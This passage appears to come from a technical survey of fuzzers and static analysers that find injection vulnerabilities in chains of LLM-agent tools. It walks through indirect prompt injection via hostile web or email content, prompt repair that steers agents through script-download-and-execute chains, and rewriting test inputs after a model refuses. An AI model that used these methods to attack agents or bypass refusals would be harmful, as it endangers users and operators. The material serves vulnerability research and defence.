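How the components are connected also matters. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference, a related property, is preserved when components are connected without feedback, meaning that no component's output can return to it through other components. Agents have feedback by design, because the results of the model's calls go back to the model. Zakinthinos and Lee also give a way to connect components that preserves noninterference with feedback, but it requires a designer to control the connections.

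### Trying every sequence

A tester could instead try to run every chain. For an agent with 50 tools, the number of ordered sequences of up to four different tools is

50 + (50 × 49) + (50 × 49 × 48) + (50 × 49 × 48 × 47) = 5,647,300.

At one minute each, these runs would take nearly eleven years on one machine. Calling the tools directly, without the model, might reduce the time to a second per sequence, or 65 days in total. Many machines could share that work, so the number of orders does not by itself make testing them all impossible.

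The arguments are a bigger problem. If a tester tries just ten sets of arguments for each tool, the total rises to about 55 billion tests, which would take around 1,750 years at one per second. Real tools accept far more than ten sets, and the harmful set may have to match something an earlier call produced, such as the path of a new file. The count also leaves out chains that use a tool twice. If the tester includes the model, each sequence needs several runs, because Yagubyan found that models vary their calls even when the request stays the same.

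The servers that Zha and colleagues collected had about nine tools on average, and nine tools can form 3,609 sequences of up to four different tools. A tester could run all of these in an hour at one per second, but trying ten sets of arguments for each tool would take almost a year. An agent connected to several servers has more tools, and the number of pairs alone grows with the square of the number of tools.

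Research on ordinary software suggests that testers may not need to try every combination. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. They counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. For example, a microwave oven that fails only at high power with the timer at 20 minutes needs two conditions. Across the software they reviewed, no failure needed more than six. In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings would have detected 97 per cent of the flaws.

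This greatly reduces the number of tests needed. A device with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values, has 10²⁰ possible settings. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of values for any four inputs, because each test sets all 20 inputs and so checks one combination from each of the 4,845 groups of four. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page the US standards agency updated in 2024, still recommends testing four-way to six-way combinations, while noting that this cannot guarantee finding every defect.

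A similar shortcut for agents would be to run long sequences that contain many short ones. If the calls in between do not matter, one run through all 50 tools contains 230,300 ordered sequences of four. A run that calls the tools in random order has a one in 24 chance of containing any given sequence of four, so 500 such runs would almost certainly contain all 5.5 million possible sequences. In practice the calls in between often matter, because one may overwrite the script that a later call was supposed to run, or close the browser page that an upload needed.

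Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may be less effective for software whose faults depend on sequences of events, and their strongest claim applies only to variables with a few distinct values. Both limits often affect agent tools, because the order of calls changes their effects and many parameters accept any text. The finding is a reason to try short chains first, but not to treat longer ones as safe.

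## What a fuzzer can use as feedback when the program is an agent

Testers cannot run every chain of tools with every possible argument, so they need a way to choose which runs to try next. Greybox fuzzers usually mutate bytes and record which code ran, but both methods work poorly on agents. Random byte changes rarely turn one English request into another, so the fuzzer has to change the wording instead, and it needs feedback other than which code ran.

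Branch coverage, the most common feedback, records which way a program goes at each decision in its code. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's behaviour depends mostly on decisions inside the model. A coding agent runs the same surrounding code whether the model chooses to read a file or to overwrite it. Conversely, a dropped network connection may trigger error-handling code that no earlier run reached, although the agent has done nothing new.

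### Sequences of web requests

Fuzzing with sequences of calls is older than agents. Many web services have a REST API, which lets other programs create, read, change and delete records by sending web requests. To delete a blog post, for example, a program must supply the post's identifier, which the service assigns when someone creates the post. A fuzzer that tests only the deletion request has to guess an identifier, so it will mostly get errors.

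Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk (2019), in *RESTler*, solved this by having their fuzzer read the service's formal specification, which lists what each request needs and what each response contains. If one request returns a post identifier and another needs one, RESTler infers that the first produces what the second consumes. It then builds sequences step by step:

1. It extends each existing sequence with every request whose required objects the earlier requests produce.
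2. It fills in the remaining parameters from a small dictionary of values and sends the requests.
3. It keeps the sequence if the service accepts the last request, and otherwise discards it.
4. It repeats the process with sequences one request longer.

The researchers tested the idea on a small blog service with a planted bug. The service failed when someone updated a post and supplied the correct checksum, a short code computed from the post's text, so a fuzzer had to create a post, read it to get the checksum, and then send the update. RESTler missed the bug when it ignored the links between requests. When it used the links but kept extending rejected sequences, it found the bug, but the search took more than 4,600 tests and 1,750 seconds. When it used the links and stopped extending rejected sequences, the search took fewer than 800 tests and 179 seconds.

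RESTler also found 28 new bugs in GitLab, a service for hosting code. One bug took four requests to trigger: create a project, create a branch in it, delete the project, then quickly edit the branch. RESTler detected bugs by checking for the status code that a service returns for an internal error, so it would have missed a request that leaked data without causing an error.

Code coverage was an imperfect guide to bugs even here. In five-hour runs on six groups of GitLab requests, the researchers compared three ways of extending request sequences, which together found 22 bugs. Extending one randomly chosen sequence at a time found 21 of them, and trying every valid extension found 16. In two groups, the random method covered less code than either alternative but found at least as many bugs.

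RESTler's approach transfers only partly to agents. It depends on matching declared fields, and *Automated Test Generation for REST APIs* (2022) found such matching inaccurate even for web services. Agent tools often declare less, because many of them accept and return plain text. For example, in the server whose file tool can write a script that its command tool then runs, neither tool's schema specifies that the command may contain the script's path. RESTler could try the calls in the right order, but it would fill the command with a word from its dictionary. It also sends its requests directly, whereas a fuzzer that tests a whole agent has to get the model to make the calls.

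### Steering a request towards a sink

AgentFuzz, the fuzzer built by Liu and colleagues, sends ordinary-language requests to a running agent and targets one sink at a time. Their example is a flaw, since patched, in a popular agent with three tools. One searches the web, one searches documents through the search engine Elasticsearch, and one searches documents after checking permissions. If the input to the permission-checking tool contains a certain keyword, the tool evaluates part of that input as code.

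AgentFuzz first analyses the agent's code to find every call to a function on a list of known sinks. From each call, it works backwards through the functions that lead there to build a call chain, which is a path through the program's own functions, as distinct from a tool chain. In the example, the call chain contains only two functions, the code-evaluating function and the search function of the permission-checking tool. The analysis stops there because no line of code calls this tool by name.

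Next, a language model reads the names in the call chain, infers what the component does and writes a seed request that should make the agent use it. This works because developers tend to name tools after their purpose.

AgentFuzz runs each seed, records which functions executed, and gives the seed a score:

F = αS + βD − P

For S, a language model compares the names of the executed functions with those in the call chain and scores their similarity in meaning from 0 to 10. D equals 1/x, where x is the length of the shortest path through the code from any executed function to the sink. If the analysis finds no such path, D is zero. P is a penalty that keeps the fuzzer from returning to the same seed forever. It rises by 0.2 each time the fuzzer selects the seed and by 0.1 each time it selects the seed's call chain.

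In the example, a request that triggers the web search and one that triggers the ordinary document search are equally far from the sink. The document search gets a higher meaning score because its name resembles the vulnerable tool's. Liu and colleagues set both α and β to 0.5, so meaning can add up to 5 points to a seed's score, while distance can add at most half a point if the shortest path is one step. With these settings, AgentFuzz searches mainly by meaning and uses distance to separate seeds with similar meaning scores.

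AgentFuzz has two ways to change a seed, and a language model chooses between them after looking at the last run:

- **The functionality mutator** rewrites the request so that the agent picks the right tool. In the example, it adds the idea of checking permissions.
- **The argument mutator** deals with conditions inside the tool. It finds the first condition that the run failed, uses a constraint solver to calculate a value that would pass, and puts that value into the part of the request that the model had copied into the tool's argument. In the example, it adds the keyword.

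When a run reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test value into the request. Its oracle monitors the sink and reports a vulnerability if the value arrives in a form the sink would act on.

Liu and colleagues tested AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents, all running on the older model GPT-4o. It found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of them, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 34 were exploitable. When the paper appeared, these vulnerabilities had received 23 identifiers in CVE, the public register of known software vulnerabilities.

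The AgentFuzz paper also tests LLMSmith, an earlier tool that analyses code without running it. LLMSmith reports a vulnerability whenever it can trace a series of function calls from a user-facing interface to a sink. Of its 342 reports on the same agents, 10 were correct. The comparison is convincing on false alarms, because AgentFuzz had none. It is weaker evidence about missed flaws, because AgentFuzz itself discovered 34 of the 35 vulnerabilities in the reference set. LLMSmith missed 25 of the 35, 16 of them because its list of sinks contained only three functions. With a longer list, it might have caught some of those 16.

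The researchers then disabled parts of AgentFuzz to see what each contributed:

| Version | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| Complete | 34 |
| Seeds chosen at random for mutation | 26 |
| Distance score only | 27 |
| Initial seeds only, without mutation | 25 |
| Standard attack inputs instead of generated seeds | 19 |

Nearly three quarters of the vulnerabilities needed no feedback, because the first request written from the function names was enough. Scoring and mutation helped with the rest. The researchers did not test a version with only the meaning score, so the benefit of measuring distance is unknown.

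AgentFuzz does not deliberately explore sequences of tools. One request may happen to cause several tool calls, but each seed targets one component, and the scoring does not reward an earlier call that sets up a later one. Liu and colleagues restrict their study to flaws that a single prompt can trigger and leave sequences of prompts to future work.

To check for missed flaws, they reviewed 83 randomly chosen sink calls from the roughly 800 that AgentFuzz had not flagged, and found one vulnerability of this kind. The agent, Devika, stored text from one prompt and passed it to the sink during a second interaction. If the same proportion held for all the unflagged calls, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten vulnerabilities, but one case is too few for a reliable estimate.

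*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a later fuzzer for MCP servers, refines the scoring by giving each request one mark for getting the agent to call the right tool and another for how far the attacker's value travelled towards the sink. The fuzzer uses these marks to decide what to change next. If the agent called the wrong tool, it rewrites the framing of the request, and if the value didn't reach the sink, it changes only the value. Starting from 39,884 code repositories, the researchers confirmed 106 new vulnerabilities by having an agent trigger each one. However, they looked only for paths inside the code of a single tool and excluded tools whose purpose is to run commands, so their search doesn't cover a chain that saves a script and passes it to such a tool.

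### Fuzzing tools without the model

Code coverage becomes useful again if the tester leaves out the model and calls the tools' functions directly, because a tool is an ordinary program whose code branches on its arguments. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. A language model reads each tool's description, selects suitable security checks and writes the first inputs. A conventional coverage-guided fuzzer then mutates the arguments while keeping them valid under the tool's schema.

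The main difficulty is telling when a run has exposed a vulnerability (the oracle problem), because a tool can open a file outside its permitted folder and still return normally. ToFu therefore has 74 checks for particular kinds of argument. One of them checks whether every file the tool opens is inside the permitted folder.

Across 273 MCP servers, Ananto and colleagues confirmed 253 bugs after discarding false alarms and duplicates. In 173 of these, a tool copied special characters unchanged into its output or a log, which does harm only if another program later interprets those characters. Three were command injections. ToFu tests one tool at a time, so it cannot reward a call that sets up a failure in another tool. It also cannot show whether a model would ever send the harmful arguments. Ananto and colleagues argue that a tool should reject such arguments anyway, because attackers can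 influence what the model writes.

### Counting a new sequence of calls as coverage

VeriGrey, the fuzzer of Zhang and colleagues, keeps the model and uses the sequence of tool calls as feedback instead of branch coverage. It tests for indirect prompt injection by keeping the user's task fixed and varying the hostile text that the agent finds in an email, a web page or another tool's output.

Each time the agent calls a tool, VeriGrey adds the tool's name and arguments to a list. If the run's sequence of calls differs from those of all earlier runs, the hostile text that produced it becomes a seed for new variants, even if the attack failed. VeriGrey allows one variant of a seed if its run used a tool that no earlier run had used, another if the run contained a new pair of consecutive calls, and a third if the whole sequence was new.

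Suppose an agent normally searches the email, finds a contact and creates a calendar event. In one run, the hostile text leads it to send an email instead of creating the event. If no earlier run had sent an email, the tool, the step from contact lookup to email and the whole sequence are all new, so the fuzzer generates three variants of the text. Branch coverage might have shown nothing new in this run.

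To produce a variant, a language model rewrites the hostile text so that the attacker's task seems to belong to the user's task.

Zhang and colleagues evaluated VeriGrey on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with simulated email, messaging, travel and banking tools. For each of 97 user tasks, the fuzzer had up to 100 runs in which to make the agent carry out a set of attacker's tasks, 8.7 on average. The score is the percentage of attacker's tasks that the agent completed at least once. The comparison program was a black-box fuzzer that ignored the tool calls and used simpler rewriting. The researchers wrote it themselves, modelled on an existing fuzzer whose code was not public. With GPT-4.1, the results were as follows:

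| Version | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box fuzzer | 37.7% | 55.2% | 7.6% | 11.3% |
| VeriGrey with simpler rewriting | 44.0% | 60.2% | 10.1% | 13.4% |
| VeriGrey without feedback | 59.6% | 79.1% | 20.2% | 21.6% |
| Complete VeriGrey | 70.7% | 88.1% | 30.1% | 43.3% |

The 33% improvement reported in the paper's summary is in percentage points. The score rose from 37.7% to 70.7%, a relative increase of 88%. The gain was smaller with the other two models, at 10.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14.1 for Qwen3 235B. All three models are older, so the success rates may not apply to current ones.

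Most of VeriGrey's gain over the black-box fuzzer comes from its rewriting. The gain was 21.9 points without feedback, and feedback added another 11.1. With the simpler rewriting, feedback added only about 6 points. The difference was largest on hard tasks, where feedback added 21.7 points with VeriGrey's own rewriting and about 2 without it. This is probably because an agent has to start on the attacker's task before its tool calls can provide any useful information about how to finish it.

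Hard tasks tend to require more steps, so the result supports the idea that tool sequences help a fuzzer find longer chains. The evidence is indirect, because the difficulty ratings also reflect how sensitive the requested action is. A success in this test also doesn't establish a multi-tool vulnerability, because some of the attacker's tasks need only one harmful call and the researchers ran no sink-only controls.

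VeriGrey records the arguments of each tool call as well as the tool's name. Yagubyan found that agents often vary their arguments when a user repeats the same request. A reworded search query would make a sequence count as new, so VeriGrey may keep some seeds because of random variation. But if it recorded only tool names, it would treat every use of a command tool as the same action. When Zhang and colleagues tested Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, one attack failed several times after the agent had started to follow the hostile text. Each attempt used a different shell command until one worked. Recording the arguments lets the fuzzer detect this kind of progress.

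### Whether data passed between the calls

Neither the AgentFuzz score nor VeriGrey's record of calls indicates whether a later call used what an earlier one produced. The server with the file tool and the command tool shows why this matters. The table gives the feedback that four runs, carried out in this order, would probably receive from a fuzzer aiming at the command tool's sink:

| Run | Meaning and distance | Sequence of tool names | Sequence with arguments |
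|---|---|---|---|
| The command tool rejects a forbidden command | High | New | New |
| The agent writes a script and stops | Low | New | New |
| The agent writes a script, then runs an unrelated program | Highest | New | New |
| The agent writes a script, then runs it | Highest | Already seen | New |

Only the fourth run completes the dangerous chain, but no column usefully distinguishes it from the third. The meaning and distance score gives both the same mark and ranks the second run last, although that run completes half of the chain. A record of tool names alone counts the fourth run as a repeat. Adding the arguments makes it new, but a run that only changed the script's file name would also be new. An oracle could still detect the harm in the fourth run, but the feedback would do little to guide the fuzzer there.

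A more suitable signal would be whether the path in the command matches that of the file just written. To detect a direct dependency, the fuzzer could check whether one tool's result appears in a later tool's arguments. VeriGrey's record does not allow this second check because it omits tool results. Even with those results, a search for identical text would miss data that the model had summarised or reworded.

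*When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) describes U-Fuzz, which tests how agents use their long-term memory. U-Fuzz decides which inputs to keep by looking at which stored entries the agent retrieves and how it ranks them. When the researchers hid the retrieved entries, U-Fuzz instead kept inputs that led to new kinds of response, and it still found more failures than random mutation or an unguided language model. However, the researchers could not tell from the responses alone whether a failure began when the agent retrieved an entry or when it used one. A tester looking for multi-tool vulnerabilities also needs to know where the data went, and Wu and colleagues built ChainFuzzer around the flow of data from one tool to the next.

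## How ChainFuzzer finds and reproduces a vulnerable chain

ChainFuzzer predicts vulnerable chains before it runs the agent, whereas VeriGrey varies the hostile text and then observes which tools the agent calls. ChainFuzzer first analyses the tools' code to predict which chains could carry data to a sink. It then gets the agent to execute one predicted chain at a time, and finally puts test data into the chain to see whether the harmful effect occurs. Each prediction specifies which tool's output should reach which later call, so the fuzzer can check a trace for that data flow as well as for the names of the tools.

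Wu and colleagues tested ChainFuzzer on 20 open-source agent applications. Each had at least 2,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, and OpenClaw had the most, with 198,000. The applications had 998 tools in total, an average of about 50 each. GPT-5.1 controlled the agents, and ChainFuzzer used GPT-4o, an older model, for tasks such as writing prompts.

The patch request, in which an agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it and runs it, can illustrate every stage. Wu and colleagues report no test of this chain, so the example needs some invented details. Real agents have the necessary tools. OpenClaw's *Tools and Plugins* lists a web search, page fetcher, file writer and command runner among the program's built-in tools, and the default settings allow all of them.

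### Predicting dangerous chains

ChainFuzzer starts at the end of the chain, searching each tool's source code for calls to known sinks. Its catalogue of sinks covers the five types of injection flaw. It includes Python's functions for evaluating code and starting other programs, as well as functions from common packages for sending web requests, querying databases and filling in templates.

Not every tool that contains such a call is dangerous, so ChainFuzzer traces the sink's argument backwards through the tool's code, from each variable to the values that produced it. It keeps the tool only if this trail leads to one of the tool's own inputs, which rules out a tool that always runs the same command. Of the 998 tools, 199 passed this test and became sink tools.

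Suppose the run tool in the example takes a file path, reads the file and passes the text to Python's exec(), which executes it as code. The run tool is a sink tool because exec() is in the catalogue and its argument depends on the path, which is an input. The download tool is also a sink tool because it passes a web address from its input to a function that sends a request.

ChainFuzzer then looks for tools that could supply each sink tool with data, tools that could supply those tools, and so on. It uses two rules. A direct link exists if a field in one tool's output matches a parameter of the next tool, or contains a part that does. An indirect link exists if one tool can save content in a file or database and another can later read or execute saved content. For the patch chain, the rules give three links:

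| Link | Type | What connects the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Search to download | Direct | The search results contain a web address, and the download tool takes one |
| Download to write | Direct | The download tool returns text, and the write tool takes text to save |
| Write to run | Indirect | The write tool saves a file, and the run tool executes saved files |

The same four tools also form shorter candidate chains, such as writing a file and running it, or searching and then sending a request to an address from the results. Wu and colleagues do not explain how they count these overlapping chains.

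These rules deliberately link too many tools. Many tools accept and return plain text, so their inputs and outputs match even when no sensible task would combine them. The helper model therefore reviews each chain and keeps it only if an agent might plausibly follow it to complete a realistic task. For example, it would reject a chain that passes a document summary to a tool that creates a database index.

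This filter left 2,388 candidate chains, an average of 12 per sink tool and 119 per application. The first stage thus removes nearly all of the about 5.6 million short sequences possible with 50 tools.

The filter works best for attacks through web pages and other outside content, which succeed only if someone's ordinary task leads the agent to call the tools in the chain. It is less suitable for attacks by malicious users, who can ask for any sequence, however odd, and may be able to use some of the chains that the model discards.

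To check the remaining chains, Wu and colleagues took ten from each application and examined every link by hand. They looked in the tools' interfaces and code for evidence that the second tool used the first tool's output, and accepted 714 of 740 links (96.49 per cent). All the links were correct in 183 of the 200 chains (91.50 per cent), and only these chains counted as correct. The sampled chains averaged 3.7 links, slightly more than the patch chain. Each application contributed ten chains regardless of how many it had, so the 91.50 per cent is closer to an average across applications than to the proportion of all chains that are correct.

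These figures measure precision, the share of predicted chains that are real. Wu and colleagues did not measure recall, the share of real dangerous chains that ChainFuzzer predicts. ChainFuzzer's two rules cover only data that passes from one tool to another, directly or through storage, so it will miss some dangerous chains, such as the browser attack that Zha and colleagues confirmed, in which the earlier calls only made the upload possible.

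The catalogue also lacks functions for deleting files and includes only Python functions. OpenClaw's community publishes plugins on npm, a registry for JavaScript packages, but Wu and colleagues do not explain how they analysed tools in languages other than Python. The first stage also requires source code, which a tester may not have if an outside company runs the tool on its own servers.

### Getting the agent to follow the chain

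The agent may not make the calls even when the chain is predicted correctly. The helper model first writes a seed prompt, a step-by-step request to use the tools in the right order for a plausible task. For the patch chain, the request might be to search for a patch, download the best match, save it as a script and run it. Wu and colleagues ran such prompts ten times each on 200 chains, and the agents completed the intended chain in 27.05 per cent of runs.

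ChainFuzzer improves the prompt with a method called trace-guided prompt solving. After each run, the helper model compares the trace with the target chain and identifies why they differ. Wu and colleagues describe five kinds of mismatch:

| Mismatch | How it could occur in the patch chain |
|---|---|
| Missing precondition | The agent tries to run a script before saving one |
| Wrong or incomplete argument | The agent saves the download as fix.py but runs another file |
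| Wrong format | The run tool expects a path but receives the text of the script |
| Permission or confirmation | The agent stops to ask the user whether it may run the script |
| Detour | The agent describes the patch to the user and never saves it |

The trace includes tool results, which VeriGrey's record omits, so the helper model can also check whether the agent saved the text it downloaded or something else.

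The helper model turns each mismatch into a constraint that the next prompt must satisfy. For the wrong file, the constraint would be that the agent must run the file it has just saved. The model then edits the prompt near the point of failure. Wu and colleagues write this step as

Pᵢ₊₁ ∈ Edit(Pᵢ, Δᵢ), such that Pᵢ₊₁ ⊨ Δᵢ.

Here Pᵢ is the current prompt and Δᵢ is the set of constraints from its trace. Edit(Pᵢ, Δᵢ) is the set of prompts that small, local changes can produce, and ⊨ means that the new prompt explicitly includes the constraints. The notation describes a goal, since a language model writes the edit and only another run can show whether it worked. Keeping the changes small preserves the instructions that the agent already follows correctly.

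Suppose the agent downloads the patch in the first run and describes it to the user. The helper model identifies this as a detour and adds an instruction to save the patch as a script. In the second run, the agent saves fix.py but runs an old script from the same folder. The helper model then names fix.py in the last step of the prompt and leaves the rest unchanged. In the third run, the agent completes the chain.

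ChainFuzzer accepts a prompt as stable only after five successful runs in a row, because agents' behavior varies between runs, as Yagubyan measured. Even an agent that reliably saves and then runs a script may sometimes choose the wrong file. ChainFuzzer stops testing a chain if it reaches a fixed limit on attempts, tool calls or time.

Five successes in a row are good evidence that a prompt isn't highly unreliable, but weaker evidence that it almost always works. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of five successes in a row is p⁵. A prompt that works half the time therefore has a 3 per cent chance of passing any given set of five runs, and one that works 80 per cent of the time has a 33 per cent chance.

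The repairs made a large difference on the 200 chains:

| Measure | Seed prompt | Repaired prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that completed the chain | 27.05% | 95.45% |
| Prompts with five successes in a row | 9.50% | 92.50% |

Across all 2,388 candidates, ChainFuzzer produced 2,213 stable prompts, a similar share. Some chains must have worked almost every time with their seed prompts, while others hardly ever did. If every seed prompt had worked 27.05 per cent of the time, only about one in 700 would have passed the five-run test, but nearly one in ten did.

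Wu and colleagues appear to have used the same 200 chains here as in their manual check of the links. If so, 185 chains had stable prompts but only 183 had passed the manual check, so at least two stable prompts led the agent through a chain with a link the reviewers had rejected. Unless the reviewers were wrong, an agent can pass the five-run test by calling the tools in the right order without data flowing through every link. The third stage still has to establish that the test data reached the sink.

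The 95.45 per cent figure also does not measure how often an agent would follow the chain during ordinary use, because the repaired prompt spells out each step, while the user in the original example only asks for a patch. This makes little difference if the attacker is a malicious user, who can write an equally detailed prompt. An attacker who controls only a web page depends on the victim's request to start the chain, and Wu and colleagues did not measure how often ordinary requests do so.

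Confirmation requests raise a similar problem. Wu and colleagues list them among the mismatches but give no example of ChainFuzzer resolving one. If the repaired prompt gives approval in advance, the result applies only to users who would have approved the step themselves.

### Testing whether the chain causes harm

Once an agent reliably follows a chain, ChainFuzzer chooses where to insert test data, based mainly on the first tool. If that tool takes content directly from the user, as a file writer can, the test data goes into the prompt. If the chain reads a web page, a file or a database record, ChainFuzzer puts the data there or replaces the value the tool returns. It tests both routes if both are plausible.

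The patch chain begins with a web search, so the test data stands in for content that an attacker could publish. ChainFuzzer might put a harmless test script into a page or into the download tool's output. The agent then saves and runs the script, although the user's prompt contains none of its text. Replacing a tool's output means the tester doesn't have to get a page into real search results, but the test then assumes that an attacker could.

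Most of the vulnerabilities that Wu and colleagues report came through the user's prompt, but the share depended on the type of sink:

| Type | Through the user's prompt | Through outside content |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 82 | 39 |
| Code injection | 53 | 26 |
| Server-side request forgery | 44 | 53 |
| SQL injection | 29 | 16 |
| Template injection | 17 | 6 |
| Total | 225 | 140 |

Outside content was the more common route only for request forgery. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because agents often take the addresses they contact from the pages they read.

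The test succeeds if it meets the conditions of the oracle for the sink type. In the patch chain, the run tool passes the script to exec(), so the code injection oracle applies. The test data must have influenced the code that reached exec(), and the code must have had its expected effect. For instance, the test script could create an empty file with an agreed name, and the tester would check for it. For request forgery, the test data must influence the destination, and the request must go to an internal address or another address the tester has chosen. For SQL injection, the test data must influence the query and cause a recognisable change, such as extra rows in the result or a characteristic error.

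If the run tool instead started the script as a separate program, ChainFuzzer would apply its looser command injection oracle, which does not require a visible effect.

When the model refuses a test input, ChainFuzzer rewrites the input and tries again. This raised the share of successful trials from 18.20 to 88.60 per cent. Wu and colleagues measured both rates on 100 vulnerabilities that ChainFuzzer had already confirmed, 20 of each type, with five trials per vulnerability. The higher rate therefore measures how reliably ChainFuzzer reproduces known vulnerabilities, and the rate for untested chains is likely to be lower.

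ChainFuzzer continues after the model refuses because a refusal protects the user but doesn't remove the weakness in the tools. If the model fails to detect a hostile input on another occasion, the tools will still carry out the operation. The result therefore applies to the tools and their connections, and doesn't measure how often the model's refusals would have prevented the attack.

For every confirmed vulnerability, ChainFuzzer saves the prompt, the test data, the trace and the evidence of the effect. In the patch example, a developer could see from the trace that the script entered through the download tool and stayed in a file until the run tool executed it. A developer who tested only the run tool would not learn where the hostile script came from.

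Wu and colleagues report 365 unique vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications and classify 302 of them as multi-tool. The total is much smaller than the number of stable prompts, possibly because some chains were harmless or because several overlapping chains exposed the same vulnerability.

### What the tests cost

The tests took 68 hours on one computer and used 236,000 tool calls and 120.8 million tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies bill for. Each application took an average of 3.4 hours, 11,800 tool calls and just over six million tokens. ChainFuzzer took about 19 minutes on average to find the first vulnerability in an application.

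The repeated runs account for a good part of the tool calls. Five successful runs for each of the 2,213 stable prompts come to 11,065 runs. If the chains were as long as those in the sample, these runs would have needed about 52,000 calls, not counting failed attempts and the tests for harm.

Wu and colleagues do not report a dollar cost, but published prices allow a rough estimate. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-5.1 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and GPT-4o at $2.50 and $10. Without discounts, 120.8 million tokens would cost between $151, if they were all GPT-5.1 input, and $1,208, if they were all output. Agents usually read far more text than they write, so the lower part of the range is more likely. Even the upper limit is only about $60 per application, or $3.31 per reported vulnerability.

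The reported token total is surprisingly low, however, averaging 512 tokens per tool call. The descriptions of 50 tools, which the model normally receives on every pass, could easily take up several thousand tokens alone. The agents may have loaded only a few tools at a time or made several calls in one pass. The total may instead leave out repeated input, in which case actual token use was higher.

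### Limits of the method

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the agent's environment. A chain that sends a request to an internal machine may fail because a firewall blocks the request, or because the target requires a password or token that the tester doesn't have. Zha and colleagues allowed for the same problem when they confirmed chains by hand, and they add that some effects appear only after a tool has been running for a long time. A chain that fails in testing may therefore still work on a user's machine.

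Conversely, the patch chain might succeed on a researcher's computer but fail in a company that blocks downloads from unknown sites. According to OpenClaw, an operator can also put the command runner on a list of forbidden tools, which overrides any setting that allows it. The agent would then need another way to run the script, so a result from the default settings would not apply.

The other limit that Wu and colleagues discuss is that the helper model can make mistakes in all three stages. It may discard a real chain, misread a trace or fail to produce a useful new test input. They describe GPT-4o's results as a conservative lower bound because a stronger model should make fewer such mistakes. This is plausible, since most of these errors would cause ChainFuzzer to miss vulnerabilities, and a false report would also have to satisfy the oracle.

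The same reasoning does not apply to GPT-5.1, the model inside the agents. ChainFuzzer might confirm more vulnerabilities with a newer model that follows long chains more reliably, or fewer if that model refuses more of the test inputs. The results with GPT-5.1 therefore don't set a lower bound for agents that use current models.

The experiment will soon be difficult to repeat exactly, because OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o on 14 January 2027 and GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. Wu and colleagues say they have released their research materials, but the paper has only "xxx" where the link should be. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they also list no CVE identifiers for their vulnerabilities. The saved prompts also depend on the model. If a developer fixes a tool and a saved prompt then fails to trigger the vulnerability on a new model, this could mean either that the fix works or that the agent no longer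 follows the chain. The developer may therefore have to repair the prompt before using it to test the fix.

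## Finding chains by analysing code without running the agent

ChainFuzzer reads the tools' code to predict chains, but it spends most of its effort running the agent. Other systems search for chains almost entirely in the code. They don't need a working installation of each tool, so they can examine tens of thousands. But they have to infer connections that don't appear in any source file.

### Recovering the missing links

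A call graph has no edge between two tools that are registered separately and never call each other, such as the file tool and the command tool, but other parts of the code can show that an agent has access to both. Developers often build agents with frameworks, which are libraries of ready-made parts for models, tools and memory. In some, a developer gives an agent its tools by passing a list of them to the function that creates the agent. An ordinary analyser treats this as a plain list, although it means that the agent may call every tool on it. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an analyser that interprets such declarations in five frameworks. In the paper's example, a research agent has a web search tool and can hand work to a second agent, which has an email tool. The analyser connects the search tool to the first agent, the first agent to the second, and the second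 agent to the email tool, and records that the email tool requires approval. This path shows that text from the web could influence an email, even though no function passes the text along.

The code can't show which tools the model will choose, so AgentFlow includes every connection that the program permits. In 5,399 agent programs, it found 238 possible paths from untrusted input through an agent's prompt to a powerful tool. However, the code that declares an agent's tools shows only that the agent can use them, not whether one tool could use another's output. Checking that requires information about what each tool reads, writes and returns.

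### From source code to a candidate chain

SCAN-MCP, the system built by Zha and colleagues, recovers this information from the source code of MCP servers. It first finds the function that carries out each tool. Servers use many programming languages and many ways of registering tools, so a language model proposes a function for each tool name. SCAN-MCP accepts the proposal only if three things are true:

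- The function is in the file that registers the tool, or in a file of the same project that the first file imports.
- The surrounding code connects the function to the tool.
- The function really is at the place the model gave.

Of the 90,200 tools in the collection, SCAN-MCP could not match 9,654 (10.7 per cent) and excluded them.

SCAN-MCP then extracts a slice, which consists of the tool's function and the project functions it calls, directly or indirectly. For calls to outside libraries, it records only the call and its arguments. Most slices are shallow. In a sample of 668 tools, 476 had calls at most one level deep.

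A model summarises each slice and lists its sources and sinks, choosing from fixed types such as "file write" and "command execution". It must cite code for each source and sink. Zha and colleagues checked these labels by hand and found that 96 per cent were correct.

To find the missing edges, SCAN-MCP then prompts a model to judge every ordered pair of tools (A, B) on whether A's output or side effect could supply data to B, for instance through a file or database record, and whether A could satisfy a precondition for running B. The model receives only the tools' names and summaries at this stage. SCAN-MCP checks both directions because a file writer can supply data to a command runner even if the command runner supplies none to the file writer.

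A server with n tools has n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so one with nine tools, about the average, has 72, and one with 22 tools has 462. At the measured rate of 0.44 seconds and 0.04 cents per pair, checking every pair on the larger server takes less than four minutes and costs about 19 cents.

SCAN-MCP then joins the links into chains and applies six fixed rules:

1. The model answered yes to at least one of the two questions for every link.
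2. The first tool has a source of untrusted input.
3. The last tool has a sink that can affect the server or send data over the network.
4. The links form a path from the first tool to the last, and no tool appears twice.
5. At least one link carries data.
6. The chain has at most three links, and so at most four tools.

The file tool and the command tool with a blocklist satisfy all six. The attacker supplies the script's text, the file tool saves it to a file, and the command tool runs that file.

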